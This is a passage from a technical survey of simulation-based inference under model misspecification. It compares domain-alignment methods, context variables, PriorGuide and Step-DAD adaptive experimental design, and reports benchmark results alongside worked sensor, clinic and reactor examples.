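Elsemüller and colleagues ran two benchmarks that let them change the likelihood or the prior separately. One is the two-means problem that Schmitt and colleagues used, again with 100 observations per dataset. They trained each network on 48,000 simulated datasets, gave the alignment methods another 48,000 unlabelled "real" ones, and tested on 1,000 more. They set λ to 1, repeated the training ten times, and reported medians.

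When a quarter or half of the observations were replaced with points at (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), both alignment methods had much lower errors and better calibration than plain NPE, NNPE and even the exact posterior. The exact posterior does badly because the replacement points average to zero and pull the sample mean towards zero. If the true mean is 1 and half the observations are replaced, the sample mean is about 0.5, and the exact posterior is centred there with a standard deviation of 0.10. A summary that ignores points at those two places would be close to the truth and would also look the same for real and simulated data.

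In the next test, the noise stayed the same and the average of the true means moved from 0 to 2.5 or 5. Plain NPE extrapolated well this time and did about as well as the exact posterior, which is nearly right because 100 observations outweigh the prior. Both alignment methods failed. The largest error in this test was 84% of the range of the true values, and the worst calibration error was 0.50, the score a method gets if its intervals never contain the truth.

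Alignment treats any difference between real and simulated summaries as an error. If the true values of one of the two means are centred at 5, a summary network that outputs the average of the observations gives real summaries near 5 and simulated ones near 0. The network can remove most of this gap by subtracting 5 from every average above 3.5. Only about 1 simulated dataset in 4,000 has an average that high, so if the posterior network adapts, the NPE loss rises by at most 0.002 nats. But a real dataset with a true mean of 5.3 now has a summary of 0.3, and the posterior network returns a narrow posterior around 0.3.

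Domain adaptation theory allows for this failure. For classification, it bounds the error on the new kind of data by the sum of three terms: the error on the old kind, the distance between the two kinds, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on both. Training reduces the first two terms but, in the example, raises the third, because a summary of 0.3 now corresponds to a true value of 0.3 in simulations and 5.3 in reality.

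Tests on simulated data would not reveal the problem, because all the methods did well on them, even those that failed badly on the shifted data. Alignment also stops the check that compares real and simulated summaries from working, since it trains the network to make them match. A user who wants that check has to keep a separate network trained without the alignment penalty.

Two other changes gave less clear results. When the noise variance was 10 or 20 times too large, NPE-MMD aligned the summaries but gained little, and NPE-DANN failed to align them at all. When the prior was too narrow, plain NPE and NNPE also became badly miscalibrated, and the alignment methods again did poorly.

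In the second benchmark, the network must infer 256 parameters, the pixels of a handwritten digit, from a blurred image. Elsemüller and colleagues trained on 50,000 images from one collection of digits. To create a wrong prior, they tested on a different collection, in which the digits have smaller margins. In the other tests, they kept the original collection but widened the blur by 25%, turned 10% of the pixels black or white, or blacked out two of the 16 rows. The alignment methods also received 1,000 unlabelled images of the altered kind. The table gives the average error over three runs, as a fraction of each pixel's range.

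| Method | Wrong prior | More blur | Bad pixels | Missing rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPE | 0.259 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| NNPE | 0.274 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.214 |
| NPE-DANN, λ = 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.130 | 0.217 | 0.180 |
| NPE-DANN, λ = 0.1 | 0.326 | 0.134 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| NPE-DANN, λ = 1 | 0.352 | 0.147 | 0.240 | 0.201 |
| NPE-MMD, λ = 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.262 |
| NPE-MMD, λ = 0.1 | 0.312 | 0.189 | 0.245 | 0.181 |
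| NPE-MMD, λ = 1 | 0.374 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.322 |

With the wrong prior, every robust method did worse than plain NPE. With the other changes, NPE-DANN was better than plain NPE at every λ. NNPE was best on bad pixels, probably because they resemble the noise it adds in training, but it didn't help with blur.

The distance between real and simulated summaries predicts these errors poorly. With the wrong prior, NPE-DANN at λ = 0.01 reduced the distance from 0.256 to 0.027, but the error rose from 0.259 to 0.329.

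These results contradict Huang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that their method also tolerates a shifted prior mean. Elsemüller and colleagues could not replicate that finding, and they point out that it rested on a single test dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because Huang and colleagues train a new network for each dataset. Still, their penalty also treats a real shift as an error to remove, so the later and much larger test deserves more weight.

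The benchmark gains also did not carry over to real data. Elsemüller and colleagues applied the methods to reaction times from an online psychology test, hoping that alignment would filter out guesses and lapses of attention. They trained the alignment methods on 32,000 simulated and 32,000 real participants, but the methods showed no clear advantage. NNPE did better on the data that the model fitted badly. Only 730 of the 133,283 remaining participants had data that looked unlike the simulations, so the penalty did little to change how the network handled them. Elsemüller and colleagues suggest running plain NPE first, then aligning a network only on the participants that NPE flags.

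### What happens as λ grows

The easiest way to make all summaries alike is to give every dataset the same summary. The distance is then zero, but the summary contains no information about θ, so the posterior that minimizes the NPE loss is the prior.

For the sensor with ten readings, a network that returns the exact posterior has an average loss of 0.22 nats, and one that always returns the prior has an average loss of 1.42 nats. If informative summaries leave a distance d between real and simulated data, their total loss is 0.22 + λd, while a constant summary has a total loss of 1.42. The constant summary therefore has the lower total loss when λ is greater than 1.2 / d, which is 2.4 for d = 0.5.

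NPE-MMD collapsed in this way in the image benchmark at λ = 1. Its error was about 0.32 in all three tests with altered images and about the same on unaltered images, where plain NPE's error was 0.10. At λ = 0.1, its error with extra blur averaged 0.189 but varied widely between runs. This is consistent with one run having collapsed while the other two did well, with errors of about 0.12.

Unless it causes a collapse, a larger λ makes the posterior wider. In a test on contaminated data with a model of animal populations, raising λ improved calibration but increased the error. A wide range of values worked on that problem, but λ = 10 often caused severe failures in the other three experiments, so a value that works on one problem can fail on another.

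Nobody has a reliable way to choose λ when the true parameters are unknown. Choosing the λ that minimizes the distance between summaries favours a collapse. So does choosing the λ at which several networks agree most, since networks that all return the prior agree perfectly. Another option is to compare data simulated from the posterior with the real data, but this penalizes a method for correctly ignoring noise.

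### One reading with two explanations

A robust method cannot always discard bad data without also discarding evidence against the prior. Suppose a sensor gives a single reading of 6. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. Only about one simulated reading in 90,000 would be this high. It could be that θ is 0 and a fault added 6 to the reading, or that the sensor works and θ is 6, and we cannot tell which from the reading alone.

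| Target | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Error if the sensor is faulty | Error if the prior is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model's posterior | 3.0 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted data (reading dropped) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Adjusted prior (standard deviation 10) | 5.9 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Any method that uses only this reading must give the same answer in both cases, because the reading is the same. An estimate t is wrong by |t| in one case and by |6 − t| in the other. These errors sum to at least 6, so at least one of them is 3 or more. The assumed model's posterior mean minimizes the larger error, but it is more than four posterior standard deviations from the truth in either case.

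A posterior with two peaks can represent both explanations. Suppose the scientist allows a 1% chance that the sensor is faulty and returns any value between −20 and 20, and a 1% chance that the prior should be ten times as wide. After the reading of 6, the chance of a fault is 41% and the chance that the prior was too narrow is 54%. Defenders of the assumed model's posterior can fairly say that this follows their own advice to extend the model and compute its posterior exactly. But the result depends heavily on the two 1% guesses. If the initial chance of a fault were 10%, the same reading would raise it to 87%.

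### Information that would separate the explanations

Knowledge of the instrument can replace one of the guesses. Maintenance records might show how often such sensors fail. If this type fails only by sticking at 60, a reading of 6 can't come from a fault, and the scientist should doubt the prior.

A second reading helps if faults affect each reading independently. With the 1% guesses, a second reading of 6 makes it about 99% likely that the prior was too narrow, and a second reading of 0 makes it about 99% likely that the first was faulty. But if the fault adds 6 to every reading, all the readings agree, and the scientist can't distinguish a faulty sensor from a narrow prior by repeating them on the same sensor. The scientist would need a different kind of sensor.

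More unlabelled data from other cases may not help either, as the clinic example illustrates. Under the assumed model, 41% of patients test positive. If the share is really 62%, the doctor might be in the hospital where 60% of patients have a bacterial infection:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Or a new virus might be triggering the test half the time, while the share of bacterial infections is still 30%:

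0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

After a positive test, the correct chance of bacterial infection is 87% in the first case and 44% in the second. The test results look the same in both cases, however many patients are tested once. Alignment relies on unlabelled data like these, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Testing each patient twice would help. Assuming the two results are independent given the infection, both would be positive for 50% of patients if only the prior were wrong and for 42% if the new virus were present.

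Labelled data settle the question more directly. Among 20 patients with a laboratory-confirmed viral infection, the doctor would expect about 4 positive tests if the test works as described and about 10 if the new virus is common. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel et al., 2025) trains a single network using both labelled real cases and alignment, so unlike RoPE it doesn't need a batch of real datasets at deployment.

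Once labelled cases have established the test's error rates, the doctor can use the unlabelled ones to estimate how many patients have a bacterial infection. If 20% of viral patients and 62% of all patients test positive, the estimate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. The doctor can then adjust the prior and keep the likelihood. If 50% of viral patients test positive, the same calculation gives 30%, and the doctor should keep the prior and correct the likelihood.

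## Preparing the network in advance or updating it during the experiment

Suppose the doctor's labelled cases show which part of the model is wrong. A network trained on the old prior and error rates can't use this information. Some researchers would have trained it on many priors and error rates from the start, so that it could stay fixed. Others would retrain it on the data that arrive during deployment.

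A network prepared in advance produces its output in milliseconds and works from the first patient, but someone must have foreseen the change. Retraining can use data from the experiment, but it takes time while the experiment is running and can't start until some data exist.

### Giving the network its assumptions as an input

Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, add an input to the network that describes the model's assumptions. They call it a context variable, C. In each training step, they draw a value of C, draw a parameter from the prior that C specifies, and simulate data with the likelihood that C specifies. The network receives both the data and C, and the loss becomes

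L(φ) = E over C of E[ −log q_φ(θ | h(x), C) ], with θ and x from p(θ, x | C)

In the clinic, C could contain the share s of patients with a bacterial infection and the rate f at which viral patients test positive. After a positive test, the network would then learn to report

0.9 s / ( 0.9 s + f (1 − s) )

This gives 66% for the original clinic (s = 0.3, f = 0.2), 87% for the hospital with more bacterial infections (s = 0.6), and 44% for the town with the new virus (s = 0.3, f = 0.5). The doctor can use the same network in all three places by changing s and f.

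The doctor still has to know which numbers to enter. If nobody knows whether s or f has changed, the doctor can try both possibilities and see whether the decision changes. With the original utility, the antibiotic is the better choice whenever the chance of a bacterial infection exceeds 33%, so the doctor would prescribe it at both 44% and 87%. Elsemüller and colleagues designed the method mainly for this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis.

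They tested it on a model of the early COVID-19 outbreak, varying the priors by raising each density to a power γ between 0.5 and 2. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √γ. With 16,384 training simulations, the network trained across these priors had an average error of 5.53 under the standard prior, compared with 5.42 for a network trained on that prior alone. Checking 1,000 priors took an estimated 26 minutes, including training, whereas training a separate network for each prior would have taken almost four days.

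In a second application, C selected a climate model, an emission scenario and one of two priors, and the network predicted when global warming would pass 1.5°C. The prediction depended on the climate model but hardly on the scenario or the prior. One network can therefore cover several likelihoods, but it gives the user no means of choosing among the climate models' different forecasts.

Standard software now includes context variables. In the library by Kühmichel and colleagues, C can set the width of a prior or switch to a different model.

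### Entering a prior as a histogram

A single number such as γ can only widen or narrow a prior. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Amortized Conditioning Engine, which lets the user supply a prior for each parameter as a histogram. (The method is unrelated to amortized cost estimation, which has the same initials.) For each training example, the algorithm creates a prior for each parameter, such as a flat distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. It then draws the parameters from these priors and simulates data, and the network learns to combine the histograms with the data.

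Chang and colleagues tested it with weak priors, whose standard deviation was 25% of the parameter's range, and strong ones, at 10%.

| Root mean squared error in the parameters | No extra information | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random time series | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Epidemic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Radio signals | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The epidemic data already determined the parameters, so a prior added little. The network was also much faster than Simformer, a comparable diffusion-based network. It drew 1,000 posterior samples for each of 100 time series in 0.05 seconds, while Simformer took about 130 minutes on the same kind of processor.

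The priors in this test were well calibrated, because their centres were scattered around the true value with the same standard deviation as the priors themselves. The results therefore show that the network benefits from good prior information, but they don't cover priors that are narrow and centred far from the true value. With such a prior, an accurate network should reproduce the error in the exact posterior.

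Separate histograms can't represent a relationship between parameters, such as diseases that spread faster also tending to clear up faster. Chang and colleagues also say their approach works only for a few parameters with smooth priors. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of histogram in their design policy, so an experimenter can't specify such a relationship there either.

### Changing the prior after training

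Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, change the prior without having trained on a family of priors. They start from a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem:

p_new(θ | x) ∝ r(θ) p_old(θ | x), with r(θ) = p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)

When the doctor moves to the hospital, r is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for a bacterial infection and 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 for a viral one. The doctor can multiply the old posterior of 66% and 34% by these ratios and rescale to get 87% and 13%, the correct answer for the hospital, without using the likelihood or training a new network.

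With many continuous parameters, weighting samples from the old posterior by r becomes unreliable if the two priors differ a lot. PriorGuide instead steers the sampling itself. It works with diffusion models, which produce a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. At each step the network supplies a score, the direction in which the log of the probability density rises fastest. PriorGuide adds a second term to it:

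new score = old score + ∇ log E[ r(θ₀) | θ_t, x ]

Here θ_t is the noisy sample at the current step and θ₀ is the clean sample it will become. The added term pushes the sample towards values that are more probable under the new prior than under the old one. To get a formula for this term, Yang and colleagues treat θ₀ as normally distributed and approximate r by a sum of normal curves, usually 20. Both approximations cause errors. Langevin steps, which are extra random moves at each noise level, reduce the error from the first, but each step requires another pass through the network.

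Yang and colleagues tested PriorGuide with strong priors on six problems. They trained a classifier to distinguish each method's samples from samples of the correct posterior. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing.

| Problem | Training prior kept | Conditioning Engine | PriorGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents (2 parameters) | 75% | 79% | 52% |
| Random time series | 73% | 56% | 51% |
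| Radio signals | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| Linear model, 10 parameters | 100% | 78% | 54% |
| Linear model, 20 parameters | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| Human perception | 98% | 82% | 72% |

PriorGuide was closest to the correct posterior on every problem. But with mild priors on the perception model, the classifier's accuracy was 88%, slightly worse than the 86% for keeping the training prior. On the linear model with 10 parameters, PriorGuide's root mean squared error was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the Conditioning Engine, even though the classifier could barely distinguish PriorGuide's samples from correct ones. A few extreme samples would explain this, since they raise the average error but barely change the classifier's accuracy.

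### Outside the trained range

PriorGuide can narrow a broad prior, but it can't safely widen a narrow one. For example, the sensor network was trained with a standard normal prior. If the scientist now wants a standard deviation of 10, the ratio r at θ = 6 is about 5.5 million, so even a small error in the old posterior there would dominate the new one. The network was also trained on almost no examples near 6.

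Yang and colleagues therefore check each new prior before using it. They set a threshold on the training prior's density so that only 0.1% of the training prior's draws fall below it, and they reject a new prior if more than 0.1% of its draws do. In the sensor example, the density reaches this threshold at 3.29 on either side of zero. The wider prior would fail the check, because 74% of its draws lie beyond those points. Every prior in their experiments passed, so the table above doesn't show how PriorGuide fails when the priors overlap too little.

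The obvious way to prepare a network is to train it on a broad prior. Suppose the sensor network took the prior's width as an input and its training included γ = 0.1 (a prior standard deviation of 3.2). Ten readings that average 6 would then be less than two standard deviations from the centre of the simulated data. If the true value is 6, the network can return the exact posterior under the wider prior, centred at 5.94, without extrapolating.

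But the ten readings from the stuck sensor also average 6, so the exact posterior is again centred at 5.94, although the true value is 0. The wider prior brought the network closer to the assumed model's posterior but moved that posterior further from the true value. Preparing the network for this case would have required including sensor faults in the simulator.

The methods differ in which changes they can absorb:

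| Method | New priors | New likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Context variables | Those varied in training | Those varied in training |
| Conditioning Engine | One smooth histogram per parameter, similar to those in training | None in the tests |
| PriorGuide | Any shape, within the range of the training prior | None |

When C is outside the trained range, the network has to extrapolate, as it does with unfamiliar data. Training on noisy data has a similar limit, since it prepares a network only for errors like the ones added during training.

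A third application by Elsemüller and colleagues shows that preparing for one change may not help with another. They compared four models of how people make quick decisions, and trained 20 networks while raising the prior on one feature to powers from 0.1 to 10. All 20 networks identified the right model almost perfectly on simulated data, but their results for which model was best differed greatly on the real data. Switching from one network to another changed the results much more than changing the prior or resampling the data did.

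The summaries of the real data also lay outside the simulated range, so the wide choice of priors had not closed the simulation gap. The disagreement was at least a useful warning, and training several networks to get it takes few extra simulations because they can all use the same training set.

Elsemüller and colleagues expect sharing one network across variants to help less when the variants behave very differently. In that case, they recommend a larger network, more simulations and longer training.

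### Retraining the policy partway through

A design policy has to cover far more situations than an inference network with a few context variables, because it must choose a good next experiment for every history that could occur. In the hearing test, only 32 of the 1,024 possible answer sequences remain after five tones, so retraining the policy at that point could focus on those.

Step-DAD, the semi-amortized method of Hedman and colleagues, builds on this. For any step τ of an experiment with T steps, the total expected information gain (EIG) of a policy π splits into two parts:

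I(π) = I_{1→τ}(π) + E over h_τ of [ I_{τ+1→T}(π | h_τ) ]

The first part is the information expected from the first τ measurements. The second is the information expected from the remaining measurements, averaged over the possible histories h_τ. Once the experiment reaches step τ, the first part is fixed and the history is known, so the best policy for the remaining steps maximizes I_{τ+1→T}(π | h_τ) for that history.

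Step-DAD works as follows:

1. Before the experiment, train an ordinary Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) policy on histories simulated from the prior.
2. Run the first τ measurements with this policy.
3. Compute the posterior for θ from the real outcomes so far.
4. Simulate the remaining measurements with parameters drawn from this posterior, and adjust the policy's weights to raise the sPCE bound on the remaining information.
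5. Continue with the adjusted policy, and repeat steps 3 and 4 later if there is time.

Hedman and colleagues tested it on three tasks. The table gives lower bounds on the total information gain in nats, with one update halfway through the experiment or just after. The conventional methods choose each measurement separately.

| Task | Measurements | Conventional | DAD | Step-DAD | Training steps before / during |
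|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one source | 10 | not tested | 7.04 | 7.76 | 50,000 / 2,500 |
| Impatience (money now or later) | 20 | 4.45 | 4.78 | 6.71 | 100,000 / 1,000 |
| Preferences between baskets of goods | 10 | 13.33 | 10.18 | 13.88 | 50,000 / 10,000 |

In source finding, the timing of the update mattered. Retraining after the first measurement gave 7.05 nats, hardly more than DAD, because one measurement gives little information about where the source is. Retraining after the eighth gave 7.88 nats. Step-DAD's advantage over DAD was 0.70 nats with two sources, 0.43 with four and 0.42 with six.

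In the preference task, the lead over the conventional method is smaller than the uncertainty in the two estimates. Asking a fixed list of five questions, updating once, and then choosing a second fixed list also reached 13.0 nats. DAD, whose policy adapts to every answer, did worse than this single-update approach because its training tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

Hedman and colleagues also ran the impatience test for 40 questions, twice as many as DAD was trained on. With updates after questions 8 and 16, Step-DAD gained at least 4.2 nats from the questions after the 16th, while the original policy gained at most 1.0 nats.

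### What the updates correct

In all these tests, the simulated participants and sources came from the model used in training, so Step-DAD's advantage didn't come from correcting a wrong model. A perfect DAD policy would choose the best next measurement for every history, so retraining could not improve on it. The 0.72-nat gap in source finding therefore measures how far DAD's training fell short.

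Hedman and colleagues stopped training DAD at 50,000 steps because more brought no significant improvement, so longer training alone would probably not have helped much. Someone who prefers preparation could still argue that DAD needed a better network. With Step-DAD, a policy trained for only 10,000 steps and then retrained for 2,500 matched or beat the fully trained DAD policy whenever the update came after the third measurement.

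In one test with a wrong model, Hedman and colleagues moved the prior for the source's location away from the one used in training. As the shift grew, DAD's EIG fell to about zero, while Step-DAD's stayed positive. The first measurements show roughly where the source is, and Step-DAD then retrains the policy for sources in that area, which may have been rare in the original training.

This works only if step 3 finds the right area. Hedman and colleagues compute the posterior by drawing 20,000 parameter values and weighting them by how well they fit the data. If those draws come from the original prior, a standard normal in each of two dimensions, only about seven lie more than 4 units from the centre. For a source that far out, the policy would train on a posterior based on a handful of points.

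Updating the network during the experiment takes modest computing time. In source finding, about a minute of inference and retraining on one graphics card gave a clear gain over DAD, and further time brought diminishing gains. Cutting the number of posterior draws to a fifth made the results worse, while doubling it changed little. A minute's pause is negligible in most laboratory work but awkward in an online survey, where DAD can supply each question almost instantly.

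### Retraining with the same wrong likelihood

Step-DAD uses the assumed likelihood both to compute the posterior and to simulate the remaining measurements, so if the likelihood is wrong, retraining can adapt the policy to a false conclusion. None of the experiments in the paper or its appendices changes the likelihood, and Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly address misspecification.

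In the hearing test with the mistaken first answer, the model's posterior lies between 0.469 and 0.5 after five tones. Step-DAD would simulate only people with thresholds in that interval. All of them would certainly hear a tone above 0.5, so playing one would provide no information. Retraining would therefore not reward the policy for playing such a tone, even though it could expose the mistake.

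Retraining doesn't help in the straight-line example either, because the outcomes don't affect the EIG of each position. The results of five measurements at x = 1 therefore provide no basis for updating the policy to measure elsewhere.

When the likelihood is wrong, each update trains the policy on a narrower range around the pseudo-true value. An update can then help only if it also changes the model, for example by estimating the rate of mistaken button presses along with the threshold. Context variables could make this faster, since a policy trained with several mistake rates would need only a new input.

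### When updating gains or loses value

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for businesses that run many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. The operator computes a policy from a simulator fitted to past data, but an unobserved variable, such as demand, may then drift. The operator can keep the policy, refit the simulator to the data the policy produces, or deliberately try other actions.

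Refitting has a blind spot. If a shop orders 50 units and sells out, the owner learns that all 50 sold but not whether 80 would have. Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which the action that the policy never takes improves by an amount D in every period. From period T₀ onwards it is the better action, but the data never show this, so refitting changes nothing however often the operator does it. By the final period T, the loss relative to the best fixed plan is at least

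D ( (T + 1 − T₀) / 2 )² − D / 4

If D is 1 and 100 periods remain after the crossover, the loss is at least about 2,500. With 200 periods it is about 10,000.

They also prove that if nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, no strategy can beat the original policy on average. Trying other actions then only costs money, so there is no free way to test for a change. If each wrong action costs at least p in an unchanged system, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a hidden change costs at least 0.85p on average in that system.

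Deliberate experiments help when the existing data are compatible with several states of the world that call for different actions, or when refitting lags behind ongoing drift. If the data are already enough to identify the right action, an experiment uses resources without improving the decision.

Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days and compared each strategy's profit with that of the unchanged policy.

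- When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than about 3%.
- When unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted at few machines, refitting did best where the shift was hidden, with gains of 12% to 18% at all but the slowest drift. Strategies that kept exploring on all machines did worse than the unchanged policy.
- When unsold stock was expensive and a hidden shift reached many machines, the median gain was 72% for limited experiments on some of the machines, 51% for refitting, and 50% and 35% for two exploring strategies.
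- When unsold stock was expensive and nothing had changed, experiments usually cost about 2% of profit compared with refitting. The exploring strategies earned 16% to 96% less than the unchanged policy.

The refitting strategy started with information that few real operators have, namely how sales respond in each of three possible demand conditions. It only had to estimate how common each condition was. This made it possible to draw conclusions about order sizes it had never tried.

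These strategies aim for profit instead of information, and none uses a policy network, so their numerical results don't apply to Step-DAD. But Step-DAD has the same blind spot, because it retrains on measurements that its own policy chose and can't learn about designs that the policy avoids.

Moving a reading to test the model can lower the EIG only slightly. For the straight-line model with an unknown intercept, the best design puts five readings at each end and has an EIG of 6.91 nats. Moving one reading to the middle lowers the EIG by 0.06 nats. If the true relationship is y = x + 0.5x², that reading will lie nearly five standard deviations from the line's prediction. An experimenter could then stop and change the model before retraining the policy.

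Choosing where to take such readings may matter less than deciding whether to take them. When a hidden shift affected many machines, Parikh and colleagues found that choosing tests at random from a list of candidates did about as well as ranking them with the simulator. The simulator was more useful for estimating the cost of a test and deciding whether to run one.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

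No experiment has yet compared a broadly prepared policy with one that retrains, and a fair test would have to give both the same amount of computing. That amount depends on how often the policy will run. In the impatience test, retraining added 1,000 steps per participant to the 100,000 done beforehand. This is only 1% more for one participant, but for 1,000 participants it adds a million steps. With the same amount of computing, a fixed policy could train eleven times as long, or on a much wider range of models.

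Source finding would be a suitable task because DAD, Step-DAD and several competing methods already run on it. The comparison should include a standard DAD policy, a second policy trained on many priors and signal models, and a retrained version of each. The broadly trained policy should be tested with and without the correct context as an input, since a user may not know what has changed. Ensembles and dropout could be added to any of these policies, though earlier tests suggest they would recover only part of the lost performance.

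Errors in the prior and the likelihood should then be tested separately. For the prior, the sources could lie further out than in the standard training, first within the range of the broad training and then beyond it. For the likelihood, the real signal could fade with distance at a different rate, again inside and outside the range of the broad training. Some runs should reserve a few measurements for random locations, to test whether retraining works better when the data include designs that the policy would have avoided.

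Besides information gain, the comparison should report how far the estimated positions are from the true ones when the analyst uses the same model as the policy. If Step-DAD kept its lead under a wrong prior but lost it under a wrong likelihood, computing time during an experiment would be better spent checking the model than retraining the policy.

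## What happens when the utility changes, and whether to build it into training

Step-DAD retrains its policy on new data but keeps the same objective, expected information gain (EIG). Sometimes the objective changes even though the model is still correct. For example, a hospital might train a network to choose tests for one treatment decision, and then a drug shortage or a new guideline changes how its doctors score the outcomes. The harm depends mainly on whether the data already collected can be used to answer the new question.

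### When the old data are enough

Suppose a working sensor gives four readings that average 0. With the standard normal prior and unit noise used before, the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.2. Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, 0. Now suppose the loss is instead 9 per unit when the estimate is too low and 1 per unit when it is too high. The best estimate is then the 90th percentile of the posterior, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.57. The expected loss is 0.78 at this estimate, compared with 1.78 at 0.

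The four readings are as useful for the new loss as for the old one, because both losses fall as the posterior narrows. The user only has to recompute the action, but this requires a network that returns a distribution. The action network in *Action-BED*, if trained on squared error, would return only the number 0. The user could not tell from that number whether the 90th percentile is 0.57 or, with a posterior as wide as the prior, 1.28, and would have to run a separate inference on the readings.

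A new utility can also depend on the same quantity but require more certainty about it. In the clinic, suppose each test loses 8 points for its price and delay. Under the original scores, the first test is worth 16 points, so the doctor orders it. After a positive result, a second test is worth 5.7 points, so a policy trained on those scores stops. Then, as before, concern about resistance lowers the score for an unnecessary antibiotic to −100. Recomputing the decision correctly changes it to waiting, given a 66% chance of bacterial infection. But the second test is now worth 34 points, and the old policy will not order it.

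### When the new utility needs other data

Suppose there are two unknown quantities, A and B, each with a standard normal prior, and a budget of four measurements. Each measurement observes one quantity with unit-variance noise. Under squared error, the expected loss for a quantity after n measurements of it is its posterior variance, 1 / (1 + n).

| Measurements of A and B | Variance of A | Variance of B | EIG (nats) |
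|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

A policy trained to estimate A takes all four measurements on A, while an EIG policy takes two on A and two on B. If the user still needs A, the specialised policy has the lower expected loss, 0.20 against 0.33. If the user needs B instead, the specialised policy's expected loss is 1, three times that of the EIG policy. Recomputing the action can't help, because the posterior for B is still the prior.

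Moving one of the four measurements from A to B raises the loss for A by 0.05 and halves the loss for B. If the need switches to B with probability q after the measurements are over, the expected losses are 0.2 + 0.8q for four measurements of A, 0.25 + 0.25q for three of A and one of B, and 0.33 for two of each. Measuring only A is best only if q is below 9%, and three of A and one of B is best if q is between 9% and 33%. A designer who can estimate q can build the possible switch into the training utility, but this is impossible for a need that nobody foresaw.

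It also matters when the user learns of the switch. If they learn of it after two measurements of A, they can use the other two on B, and both variances end at 0.33, provided the policy can change its objective partway through.

An EIG policy is also specialised to one loss, so it does not prepare equally well for every later decision. *Action-BED* proves that, under some regularity conditions, minimizing an expected loss is the same problem as minimizing a matching measure of posterior uncertainty. EIG matches the log loss, for which the "action" is to report a whole probability distribution over the parameters. An EIG policy favors whatever is easiest to learn about. If measurements of B had a noise standard deviation of 3, the EIG would be 0.80 nats for four measurements of A, 0.75 for three of A and one of B, and 0.65 for two of each, so the policy would never measure B.

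Something similar happens in a simulated perception test in *ALINE*. Observers respond to stimuli of varying strength, and four parameters describe each observer: the threshold, the slope of the response curve, and the rates of lucky guesses and lapses. QUEST+, an established method that targets all four at once, estimated the threshold and slope well. It estimated the guess and lapse rates clearly less well than two methods that targeted them, because the threshold and slope are easier to learn and dominated its choice of stimuli.

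### What a new utility does to TNDP

In TNDP, the decision-making network of Huang and colleagues, the utility affects training only through the reward for the query head, which chooses experiments. The prediction head learns only from simulated outcomes. If the utility changes, the user can therefore recompute the final decision from the predictions, but the query head will still choose experiments for the old utility.

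Since the reward is computed from the prediction head's output, one could freeze that head and the shared body and retrain only the query head. The predictions may be somewhat less accurate for the new experiments, because the prediction head was trained on histories of experiments that the old policy chose.

The predictions also limit which utilities the user can switch to. TNDP predicts a separate mean and standard deviation for each outcome and treats the outcomes as independent. These predictions are enough for a utility that adds up outcomes, because the expected sum depends only on the individual means. They are not enough when the utility depends on how outcomes vary together.

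Suppose an engineer can pick two of three settings for a machine learning algorithm. The first two settings are nearly identical, so their accuracies rise and fall together. Both have a predicted accuracy of 80 points, and the third, which is unrelated to them, has 79. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 4. If the utility is the sum of the two accuracies, the engineer should pick the near-identical pair. If only the better of the two counts, the comparison looks like this:

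| Pair | Expected best, assuming independence | Correct expected best |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| First and third | 81.8 | 81.8 |

With independent predictions, the engineer again picks the two nearly identical settings and loses 1.8 points. The second setting adds nothing because it does well only when the first does.

The two main tests of TNDP could not have revealed this weakness. In the search for good algorithm settings, the utility was a sum of accuracies. In the treatment task, the utility depended on which treatment worked best for a patient, but Huang and colleagues generated the outcomes of the four treatments from independent random functions. To fix the weakness, they suggest either outputting a joint normal distribution or predicting the outcomes one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones.

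### Why train on the utility

No network represents a posterior perfectly, and some errors matter far more for a decision than others. In 2011 Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed loss-calibrated inference, which chooses an approximate posterior by the quality of the decisions it leads to.

Suppose θ is a reactor's temperature relative to its normal level. The exact posterior has two peaks: θ comes from N(0, 1) with 90% probability and from N(8, 1) with 10% probability. If θ is above 6, the reactor is damaged, which is a loss of 20. Shutting it down is a loss of 1. The probability that θ exceeds 6 is 9.8%, so running the reactor has an expected loss of 1.95, and the operator should shut it down.

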